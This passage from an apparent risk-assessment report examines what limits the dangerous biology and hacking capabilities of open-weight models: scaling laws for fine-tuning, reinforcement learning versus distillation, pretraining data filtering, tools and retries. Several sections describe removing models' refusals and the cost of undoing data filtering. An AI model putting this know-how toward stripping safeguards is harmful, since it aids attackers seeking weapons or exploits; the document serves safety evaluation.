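The most useful missing experiment would be to take models of several sizes from one family, remove their refusals, and give each the best domain training possible on a fixed budget. None of the studies described here does this in biology or cyber attack, and there appears to be no public example elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave worst-case domain training only to gpt-oss-120b. Repeating it on gpt-oss-20b would have added a second size from the same developer and release, though two sizes would still be too few to show the shape of the relationship between size and capability.

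Several narrower comparisons also seem to be missing from the public record:

- **Equal spending.** Training costs rise with size, so the computing that pays for one round of training on a 70B model could pay for roughly nine on an 8B model. An attacker would care about what each model can reach for the same money, while published comparisons mostly give each model similar training.
- **The break-even point.** Nobody seems to have measured how much domain training a small model needs to match a larger one that has only lost its refusals. In some fields, no affordable amount may be enough.
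- **Long tasks.** The Safety Gap study used single questions. A comparable series of altered models, from small to large, attempting a simulated network attack or planning a long laboratory project would be closer to what an attacker needs.
- **Written answers to dangerous questions.** FAR.AI didn't check whether the models' answers to harmful requests were correct. A small model might fall further behind a large one there than it does on multiple-choice questions.
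- **Total and active parameters.** A comparison that varied these separately would help with models such as gpt-oss-120b, whose two sizes are so far apart.

Some of these gaps may exist because the results would be sensitive. A developer that measured how easily a small model could be trained to match a large one would have good reason not to publish the details. But it could report the scores at each size without explaining how it trained the models, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b.

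## Can fine-tuning add abilities that the starting model lacks?

Fine-tuning can add abilities that a model lacks, most clearly when the training examples come from a stronger model. When a model learns only from its own attempts, training mostly makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Some 2026 experiments, however, found that models also learned new procedures this way. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles.

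### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

If a model solves a kind of problem once in 50 tries, and training raises that to 25 in 50, the training has brought out an ability the model already had, which is called elicitation. If the model would not have found a solution in any realistic number of tries before training, but finds one afterward, the training has added a new ability.

If fine-tuning only elicits abilities the starting model already has, that model limits the result. Larger models generally know more, so a small model would stay behind a large one that got the same fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can also teach new abilities, an attacker with enough good data might bring a small model level with a much larger one that has only had its refusals removed.

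Researchers mostly study the question in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. The assumption that their results also hold in dangerous fields seems safer for cyberattacks, which are close to programming, than for biology, where more depends on factual knowledge and checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory.

### Early laws for fine-tuning

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much a model's pretraining is worth when someone fine-tunes it in a new field. They pretrained models of many sizes on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on code in the Python programming language, and tested how well they predicted unseen code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone, and worked out how much extra Python those would have needed to do equally well. That extra amount is the benefit of pretraining,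 expressed as data. As long as fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

T = k × F^α × N^β.

Here T is the pretraining benefit and F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both measured in characters of Python. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent vocabulary and word positions. For models pretrained on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

These constants roughly reproduce the paper's examples. For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and a single character of fine-tuning data, the formula gives a benefit of about 360 million characters, and Hernandez and colleagues give 370 million. For a 40-million-parameter model and 300,000 characters, the formula gives a benefit of about 470 times the fine-tuning data, while the paper's graph shows roughly 1,000 times. A single prediction may therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

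Making the model ten times larger multiplies the benefit by

10^0.38 ≈ 2.4,

while ten times more fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 10^0.18, or about 1.5. To get the same 2.4-fold increase from data alone, someone would need about 130 times as much. (The paper rounds this to 100.)

The 2.4 is a multiple of data, so it doesn't mean that the larger model is 2.4 times as capable. It also leaves out part of the larger model's advantage, because the formula compares each model with one of its own size, and larger models usually get more out of the same data.

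Adding other programming languages to the pretraining text changed k to 210,000 and α to 0.096, and left β at 0.38. With 300,000 characters of Python, those constants give almost four times the benefit of pretraining on text alone, a larger gain than a tenfold increase in model size would give.

When Python training data was plentiful, the smallest models did better if they were trained from scratch than if they were pretrained first. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect of pretraining "ossification". They didn't find out whether better training settings would have fixed it, or whether it also happens in large models.

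Three years later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a joint law to models with 1 to 16 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for translation and summarising. It predicts the model's error, L, from its size and its fine-tuning data:

L = A / (N^a × F^b) + E.

A, a, b and E are constants that differ by task, and E is the error that remains however good the model is. The researchers found that a larger model usually helped more than a longer pretraining run. In some cases the law predicted the 16B results badly, which they attributed to having few model sizes to fit and to an unstable pretraining run.

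Under this law, a small model can match a large one if it gets enough extra data. Setting the two errors equal gives

F(small) / F(large) = (N(large) / N(small))^(a/b).

If a and b are equal, a model one tenth the size needs ten times as much data. If a is twice b, it needs a hundred times as much.

Taken literally, the law also implies that unlimited data would bring a model of any size down to the same error, E. That can't be right for very small models, which have little room to store what they learn, and the researchers fitted the law only to cases where data was scarce. They also tried a version that adds the effects of size and data instead of multiplying them:

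L = A / N^a + B / F^b + E.

In that version, a small model keeps a shortfall of A / N^a that no amount of data removes. The two versions fitted almost equally well. In the experiments that varied model size, the average error on held-out results was 0.0048 for the first and 0.0079 for the second. So the laws show that size and data can partly replace each other, but not whether size sets a hard limit.

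*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) confirmed the power law for fine-tuning data but changed the formula by adding a "transfer gap", a penalty for the distance between the pretraining text and the new field. More pretraining can't remove the penalty, although more fine-tuning data shrinks its effect. The study used a single model with 2.8 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the role of size. The paper also notes that a different formula might predict better.

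All three studies measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it completes tasks. They also predate developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear how far their findings would extend to reinforcement learning.

### How counting tries separates the two claims

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, to try to distinguish eliciting existing abilities from teaching new ones. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the following invented example, each model faces 100 problems and has the same chance per try on every problem it can solve and no chance on the others.

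| Model | Problems within reach | Chance per try on those | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10% | 6% | 39% | 60% |
| After training that only elicits | 50 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| After training that teaches | 75 | 40% | 30% | 75% | 75% |

On a single try, both trained models score 30 percent. With 100 tries, the untrained model scores higher than the one that training only made more reliable, because that model no longer finds solutions to ten of the problems. The untrained model scores lower than the model that learned something new, however many tries it gets.

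Real results are harder to interpret because, as with OpenAI's simulated networks, a model that scores zero may still have a rare ability, even after 1,000 tries. With many tries, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. In principle, a model that typed at random would eventually produce any solution, so an ability is only "missing" relative to some number of tries.

Attackers can check exploit code by running it, so even without fine-tuning they may be able to solve any task the starting model gets right at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). Someone following a laboratory procedure can't try 100 versions, so fine-tuning that only draws out abilities the model already has could still make it far more useful to them.

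### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with few tries, but the starting models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries.

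In one of their training runs, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share the model could solve within 256 tries fell. The starting models' success doesn't seem to be luck, because when the researchers read the reasoning for 25 hard problems that a starting model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24.

Later studies have found the same pattern. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, report that the questions models could no longer solve after reinforcement learning outnumbered those they could newly solve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5B model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but the untrained model could solve all 29 when given 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical report, found that first-try accuracy rose by about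 two points while the share of problems solved within 64 tries fell by about three.

The changes behind such gains can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4B model and raised its first-try score on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the original model begin its answers with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

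Since the untrained model wrote 96 percent of those answers, it must have had most of the necessary skill. But a few tokens at the right points can redirect a whole solution, so training may still have taught the model something. The trained model was also still ahead at 16 tries, by 40 percent to 30 percent.

The evidence that fine-tuning can add abilities comes mostly from longer or more controlled training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes *ProRL* (2025) as arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its starting version fails even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the idea on a model they had trained from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none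 of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries.

The model did this by learning to combine several steps into one. These shortcuts became common only late in training, which may be why shorter runs seem only to elicit abilities the model already has. The researchers found something similar in a 4B language model trained to simplify logic circuits. Before training, it rarely solved problems at the four harder levels, even in 1,024 tries. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 tries.

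However, the hard problems in both experiments were hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution was longer than the output the researchers allowed. The starting models could already do the individual steps, and training gave them the shorter route they lacked. Models whose earlier training had seldom included several simplifying steps in a row never reliably found the shortcuts.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar dependence. Reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to chain calculations if its earlier training had included some chained examples. Without them, the model didn't improve, although it could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this result conflicts with a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

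A reward can only strengthen something the model produces at least occasionally. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues showed this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The starting probability mattered more than the model's size. A 7B model that already produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably, but a 1.7B model that started at about 0.5 percent and an 8B model that never produced it both failed to learn it.

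If a training round has 16 attempts, for example, the chance of at least one success to reward is

1 − (1 − 0.035)^16 ≈ 43 percent

for the 7B model, but only about 8 percent for the 1.7B one. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn things they had almost never produced before. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a related result in theory. If only the final answer earns a reward, improving much on the starting model can, in the worst case, take an exponentially large number of scored attempts.

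The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Reinforcement learning can produce new procedures when the model already has the component skills, training is long enough, and the feedback can guide learning, but typical runs have mostly drawn out abilities the model already had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, still called the debate unresolved. In biology, giving useful partial credit would require someone who can recognise a half-right answer, so the conditions for learning something new are probably harder to meet there than in mathematics.

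### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't require the weaker model to find a solution first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares it with reinforcement learning on models of the same size. DeepSeek gave a 32B Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. Without using reinforcement learning, it trained another 32B Qwen model and some smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with its much larger R1 model.

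The table gives first-try scores in percent. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
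| 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the stronger model | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. A 32B model can evidently learn more than it did from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A disappointing result from reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint can't improve further.

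Distillation also made up for a difference in size. The 14B distilled model beat the 32B reinforcement-learning model on all four tests. The 7B distilled model beat it in mathematics, where it had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen specialised in the subject, but not in science or programming.

Size still limited what the distilled models could learn. Scores rose with each increase in size, but even the 32B model scored below R1 on all four tests. The 1.5B model did fairly well on the easier mathematics problems but got less than half of R1's score on GPQA's science questions.

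Yue and colleagues found evidence that distillation gives a model new abilities as well as bringing out those it already has. The distilled 7B model stayed ahead of its starting version even when both had many tries. Models trained by reinforcement learning lost their lead over their starting versions in the same kind of test.

Reinforcement learning seems to work better on a strong starting model. It raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 671B model from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The 32B Qwen model reached 47.0 percent, and a 7B mathematics model reached 22.3 percent. DeepSeek's earliest attempts, on a 7B and a 16B model, brought no meaningful improvement.

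These models differ in more than size, so their scores don't isolate the effect of size. But the pattern fits the film-quotation experiment, because a stronger model produces more correct answers for training to reward. The 7B mathematics model and the 4B model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained both improved, so there is no fixed minimum size.

To use distillation, an attacker needs a stronger model that will answer questions in the dangerous field, and closed models often refuse or filter such questions. Distillation still worked to some extent when Kaunismaa and colleagues trained 8B and 70B models on a closed model's outputs, but it added little to gpt-oss-120b's hacking scores.

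Distillation also makes a model's capability ceiling depend on what other models exist. When a stronger model becomes available to generate training examples, fine-tuning can take an old checkpoint further than it could before.

### Predictions for small and large checkpoints

Each way of improving a model implies something different about how size limits the result.

| What further training does | Small checkpoint | Large checkpoint |
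|---|---|---|
| Makes existing abilities more reliable | Approaches what it could already solve in many tries, then levels off | Levels off higher, because it could solve more to begin with |
| Combines known steps into new procedures | Improves only where it already knows the steps | Knows more steps, so it can probably gain more |
| Passes on a stronger model's skills | Can overtake a larger model that lacks such training | Absorbs more, but has less left to learn |
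| Adds knowledge from specialist text | Needs far more data to catch up, and may run out of room | Needs less data for the same result |

If fine-tuning only draws out abilities a model already has, testers can estimate the most it could achieve without domain training. They can remove the model's refusals, give it many tries at each problem, and count how many problems it ever solves. Suppose a small model solves 10 percent of problems on the first try and 40 percent within 256 tries, while a large one solves 25 percent and 70 percent. Training could take the small model past the untrained large one, but only to about 40 percent, while the same training could take the large one to about 70 percent.

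That estimate is too low if fine-tuning also teaches the model new abilities. The error is likely to be largest for small models trained on examples from a much stronger model, since they have the most to learn. A low score from a small model is therefore more reassuring in a field where good training examples are scarce. If the results from harmless fields carry over, large models should keep more of their lead over small ones in biology, where an attacker needs broad knowledge and can't easily check answers, than in the parts of cyber attack that resemble ordinary programming.

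## What besides parameter count sets the ceiling?

Two open-weight models of the same size can have very different capability ceilings. Newer training methods produce more capable models at a given size, and gaps in the training data can leave a model without facts an attacker would need, although a web search may supply some of them. Size itself is also ambiguous, because many recent models store far more parameters than they use for any one token.

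### Total and active parameters

The model card that OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b gives both counts for each model.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion | 5.6 |
| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.4 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 | 4 |
| Layers | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB | 4.8 |

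Both models use four experts per layer for each token, so the main difference is that the larger one has more experts available. A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and its active parameter count largely determines how much computing each token takes.

Neither ratio predicts how the two models compare on every kind of task. These are their scores, in percent, at the highest reasoning setting.

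| Test | What the model has to do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in public software projects | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| HealthBench | Respond to realistic health conversations | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | Respond to the most difficult of those | 30.0 | 10.8 |

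gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b perform almost equally well in mathematics and in fixing software, but the larger model is well ahead in science and health, where stored knowledge matters more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access, gpt-oss-120b got 16.8 percent right and gpt-oss-20b got 6.7 percent.

In the preprint *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found a similar link between total size and knowledge across many more models. Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores, and active parameters for 41 percent.

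Total size still leaves a third of the variation unexplained. Li's choice of questions may also have strengthened the link. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions that larger models answer better.

Ranking models by total or active parameters can put them in the wrong order of capability. DeepSeek's distilled 14B model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has more active parameters than gpt-oss-120b, but it scored 59.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1. DeepSeek's 671B R1 has about thirty times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b, yet both scored 71.5 percent on the same test. Each developer tested its own models, so small differences in these scores would mean little, but a thirtyfold difference in size should affect the scores noticeably if size were decisive.

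### How newer small models catch up

R1 came out in January 2025 and gpt-oss-20b less than seven months later. Small models often match much larger ones from a year or two before. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed the "densing law" to estimate how fast this happens. The paper first appeared as a preprint, then in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

The law concerns capability density. To find a model's density, the researchers estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, then divide by the number the model actually has. A 3B model that performs like a 6B reference model has a density of 2. If ρ is the density of the densest open model available at time t, the law says

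ln ρ = A × t + B,

where A and B are constants. In other words, the highest density doubles at regular intervals. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, give the doubling time as about 3.3 months, based on 29 open-weight base models. Li gives the more recent figure of about 3.5 months. Tsinghua University, where the researchers work, credits improvements in model architecture, training algorithms and data processing.

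If density doubles every d months, the size needed for a fixed score halves in the same time:

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(−t/d).

Suppose the smallest model that reaches a certain score today has 70 billion parameters. After 12 months, with d = 3.5, the smallest would have

70 billion × 2^(−12/3.5) ≈ 6.5 billion.

With d = 3.3, it would have about 5.6 billion parameters. Either way, the required size falls more than tenfold in a year, from a model that needs specialised hardware to one that can run on a good home computer.

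A rule that exempted small models from testing would therefore weaken quickly. After a year, a 10-billion-parameter cutoff would exempt models about as capable as a 108-billion-parameter model was when the rule began. The densing law applies only to new releases, though, so a checkpoint downloaded in 2024 doesn't become more capable for its size as it ages.

The law describes a trend in the best models, so it doesn't reliably predict how two particular models will compare. Li illustrates it with a 7B model from 2026 that matches a 70B model from 2023, but a tenfold reduction over three years corresponds to a doubling time of almost 11 months. At the law's 3.5 months, a model with about 56 million parameters would match the 70B model by 2026, which seems implausible. The reduction from R1 to gpt-oss-20b was 32-fold in under seven months, when the law predicts roughly fourfold, but R1 was probably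 not the smallest model that could have reached 71.5 percent at the time.

A more basic objection is that the law rests on benchmark scores. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, so they calculate relative density from widely used tests. Developers may train small models on material similar to those tests, and measured density can then rise faster than the models' usefulness on unfamiliar work. The researchers expect the law to hold for "a considerable period" but can't say how long.

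### Facts don't shrink as easily

Li accepts that newer models fit more reasoning into fewer parameters but argues that the same isn't true of facts. A model can learn a shorter method for solving equations, but it can't derive the year a museum opened and has to store it.

To test this, Li compared 100 open-weight models with known release dates. At a given size, scores on the factual questions rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. By Li's calculation, the densing law predicts about 1.29 points a month.

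If Li is right, a small model from 2026 may match a large one from 2024 at solving problems and still know fewer obscure facts. The two gpt-oss models, released together, differ in the same way. Small models should then improve more over time at cyber attack than at biology. However, Li's questions were about researchers, institutions and places, so the result may not apply exactly to laboratory science.

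Storage limits everything a model knows, but not necessarily what it knows about one field. Li cites estimates that a model can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and reckons that a founding year takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 1B model could hold at most

2 billion / 9 ≈ 220 million

facts of that kind. The important facts of a single specialism would probably fit many times over. A small general-purpose model is more likely to lack them because its training spread that space across every subject, or because its developer left them out.

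### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can remove text about dangerous subjects before pretraining, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on several models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. The strictest filter removed the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology.

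On biology questions that didn't show the answer options side by side, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps (rounds of weight adjustments) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the other safeguards in the study but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

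Filtering doesn't always have such a large effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. Scores on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent, measured relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

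In a University of Oxford press release, *Deep Ignorance* co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The paper is more cautious about how durable filtering is. It describes 300 million tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the text the models had already been trained on, as "not a very large amount" of training. It also points out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost.

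The authors think the harder part would be getting good training material. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, though they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Dangerous material might be much harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere published a similar test on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some without the viral ones.

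Filtering had more effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models' score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered models, which had not been trained on viral data, gained only 0.071. On proteins that don't come from viruses, both groups gained about 0.23.

Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance at every size. Even for the 3B model, the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size. Larger models improved more with each step of training, but filtering had left them further behind, so they needed more training. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, which they didn't test.

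They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, with a single training run at about $50. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models withstood runs of that length, so a $50 run may only partly reverse the filtering. Both estimates leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is low for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

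The two studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Filtering withstands fine-tuning far longer than refusal training does, but someone with the right data can undo much of its effect for little money. The main obstacle is getting that data, so Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to either the data or the models.

Their evidence is limited because they trained each model only once and most of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses. Predicting the properties of viral proteins is also some way from being able to cause harm.

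Filtering may leave more knowledge in a model than tests reveal. Scale AI reports that filtered biological models may retain knowledge their developers tried to exclude. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4 percent of biological AI models that aren't language models have any safeguards.

### Why halving the biology data changed so little

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b seems at first to contradict these results. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for that model but not for its closed model o4-mini, which scored about the same on general tests such as GPQA and AIME. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data they had used on gpt-oss-120b, and the two models' biology scores were about the same.

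The comparison is informative but not a controlled experiment. The two models differ in more than their biology data, so some other advantage of gpt-oss-120b could have hidden a loss from the halving. The comparison also doesn't show what difference OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous material made.

Discarding half of a dataset at random is unlikely to remove a subject, because important facts appear in many documents. If a fact appears in n documents, the chance of losing every copy is 0.5^n. If a developer instead uses a filter that catches 99 percent of the relevant documents, the chance is 0.99^n, assuming the filter's misses are independent.

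| Documents containing the fact | Chance that all disappear after random halving | Chance that all disappear after strict filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 37% |

Removing half the documents would still leave almost every fact that appeared in ten of them, usually in about five. If OpenAI instead kept every document but showed each one to the model half as often, no facts were removed from the data. A model usually needs to see a fact more than once to learn it, so halving the data should do the most damage to rare, specialist knowledge. General biology tests might not detect that loss.

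The last row also shows why strict filtering is harder for widely published facts. A filter that misses one document in a hundred will probably let through at least one of 100 copies of a fact, although a single copy may not be enough for the model to learn it.

The protein study provides some direct evidence that which training data is removed matters more than how much. In the 650-million-parameter model, a narrow filter that removed 0.11 percent of the training entries increased error on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing 4.8 percent, about 42 times as much, increased it by 0.161. The narrow filter had almost two thirds of the larger removal's effect because it removed all of one important category.

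Wallace and colleagues infer from the o4-mini comparison that attackers may not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss-120b more biology text. This inference is reasonable for ordinary biology, which the model has already been trained on extensively. It is weaker for the hazardous material that OpenAI tried to remove entirely, because the model may have much more to learn there.

### What tools can make up for

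A search tool gives a model access to facts it hasn't stored, so it should help a small model most. OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss are consistent with this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, tools raised the larger model's score from 14.9 to 19.0 percent and the smaller one's from 10.9 to 17.3 percent, which narrowed the gap from 4 points to 1.7. On GPQA Diamond, tools narrowed the gap from 8.6 points to 6.7.

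Tools can also get around data filtering by supplying the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 biology questions written for the study, each paired with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered ones. Another kind of safeguard made models worse at using such passages, but no safeguard in the study withstood the passages combined with further training.

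The passages were designed to make the questions easy, so the experiment mostly shows that a filtered model can still understand text it is given. It doesn't show that the model could plan a long project from scattered papers. According to the paper, a person could also look up easily found information without the model. The model adds most where the sources are difficult to understand or combine.

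How much tools help depends on what limits the model. Browsing helped gpt-oss-120b in biology but not in hacking, where missing facts were rarely the problem.

### Reasoning longer, voting and retrying

Someone with a fixed model can also use more computation on each answer. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and they write out longer reasoning before answering at the higher settings. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens per problem on average. This table gives scores in percent, and the AIME and GPQA scores are from tests without tools. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

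| Test | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

The small model at its high reasoning setting easily beats the large model at its low setting in mathematics, but remains more than 10 points behind it in health conversations. Extra reasoning can make up for smaller size when a model can work out the answer, but it helps much less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

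Voting on repeated answers mainly corrects occasional mistakes, and it didn't raise gpt-oss-120b's biology scores. The model was already using its highest reasoning setting, which may have left few such mistakes to correct.

Retrying works better when the attacker can recognise a success. To estimate how many tries gpt-oss-120b would need on the professional hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues used the formula

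pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one try and α reflects how much the tries resemble each other. If they are independent, α is 1. If α were 0.5, 100 tries would be worth only 10 independent ones, because the model would keep repeating the same mistakes.

The formula gave an estimate of 367 tries for a 75 percent success rate. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many while privately searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed.

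## How far can the published results be extended?

The published results are a reasonable guide to models slightly larger than those already tested, and to training budgets up to about twice as large. Forecasts beyond that range depend heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses. Test scores are an even less reliable guide to real harm. In the largest laboratory trial with novices, AI helped much less than one might expect from the models' benchmark scores.

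### Larger models

In FAR.AI's Safety Gap study, biology accuracy rose from about 55 percent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent for one with 405 billion. The simplest way to extend this trend is to assume that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. The gain per tenfold increase is

(85 − 55) / log₁₀(405) = 30 / 2.61 ≈ 11.5 points.

A model with one trillion parameters is three tenfold steps above 1 billion, and one with ten trillion is four, so the forecasts are

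55 + 3 × 11.5 ≈ 90 percent,

55 + 4 × 11.5 = 101 percent.

Scores cannot follow the line indefinitely, because it eventually reaches an impossible 101 percent. The line is also too low between its end points. It gives about 65 percent for an 8B model and 76 percent for a 70B one, while Dombrowski and colleagues measured 73 percent and 82 to 83 percent. Scores rose quickly among the small models and then flattened.

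A straight line always fits two points perfectly, and so do many other curves, so the fit is no evidence that the trend is straight. A common alternative is to plot the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. Log-odds can rise without limit while accuracy stays below 100 percent.

| Forecasting method | One trillion parameters | Ten trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
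| Straight line through 1B and 405B | 90% | 101% |
| Log-odds line through 1B and 405B | 88% | 93% |
| Straight line through Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 86% | 89% |

The three forecasts are within 4 points of each other at one trillion parameters but 12 points apart at ten trillion. This fits with *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which found that trends fitted to small models held up over a tenfold increase in size, but that small sampling errors grew large beyond that. One trillion is about 2.5 times 405 billion, while ten trillion is about 25 times.

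The forecast is also surprisingly sensitive to the smallest model's score. FAR.AI's detailed results put the released 1B model at 57 percent rather than 55. Starting from 57, the straight line reaches just under 100 percent at ten trillion parameters instead of exceeding it, so the forecast is no longer impossible, though it is still implausible.

For newer models, it isn't clear which parameter count to use. The Llama models use all their parameters for every token, but gpt-oss-120b uses only a small share. The straight-line forecast for gpt-oss-120b is 79 percent using total parameters and 63 percent using active ones.

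All these forecasts are for models that have had their refusals removed but have had no domain training. They are also a poor guide to how much more useful a larger model would be, because a small gain near a test's maximum score can mean a large drop in errors. A rise from 85 to 90 percent means a third fewer errors, and errors matter a great deal in long tasks.

### Smooth scores and long tasks

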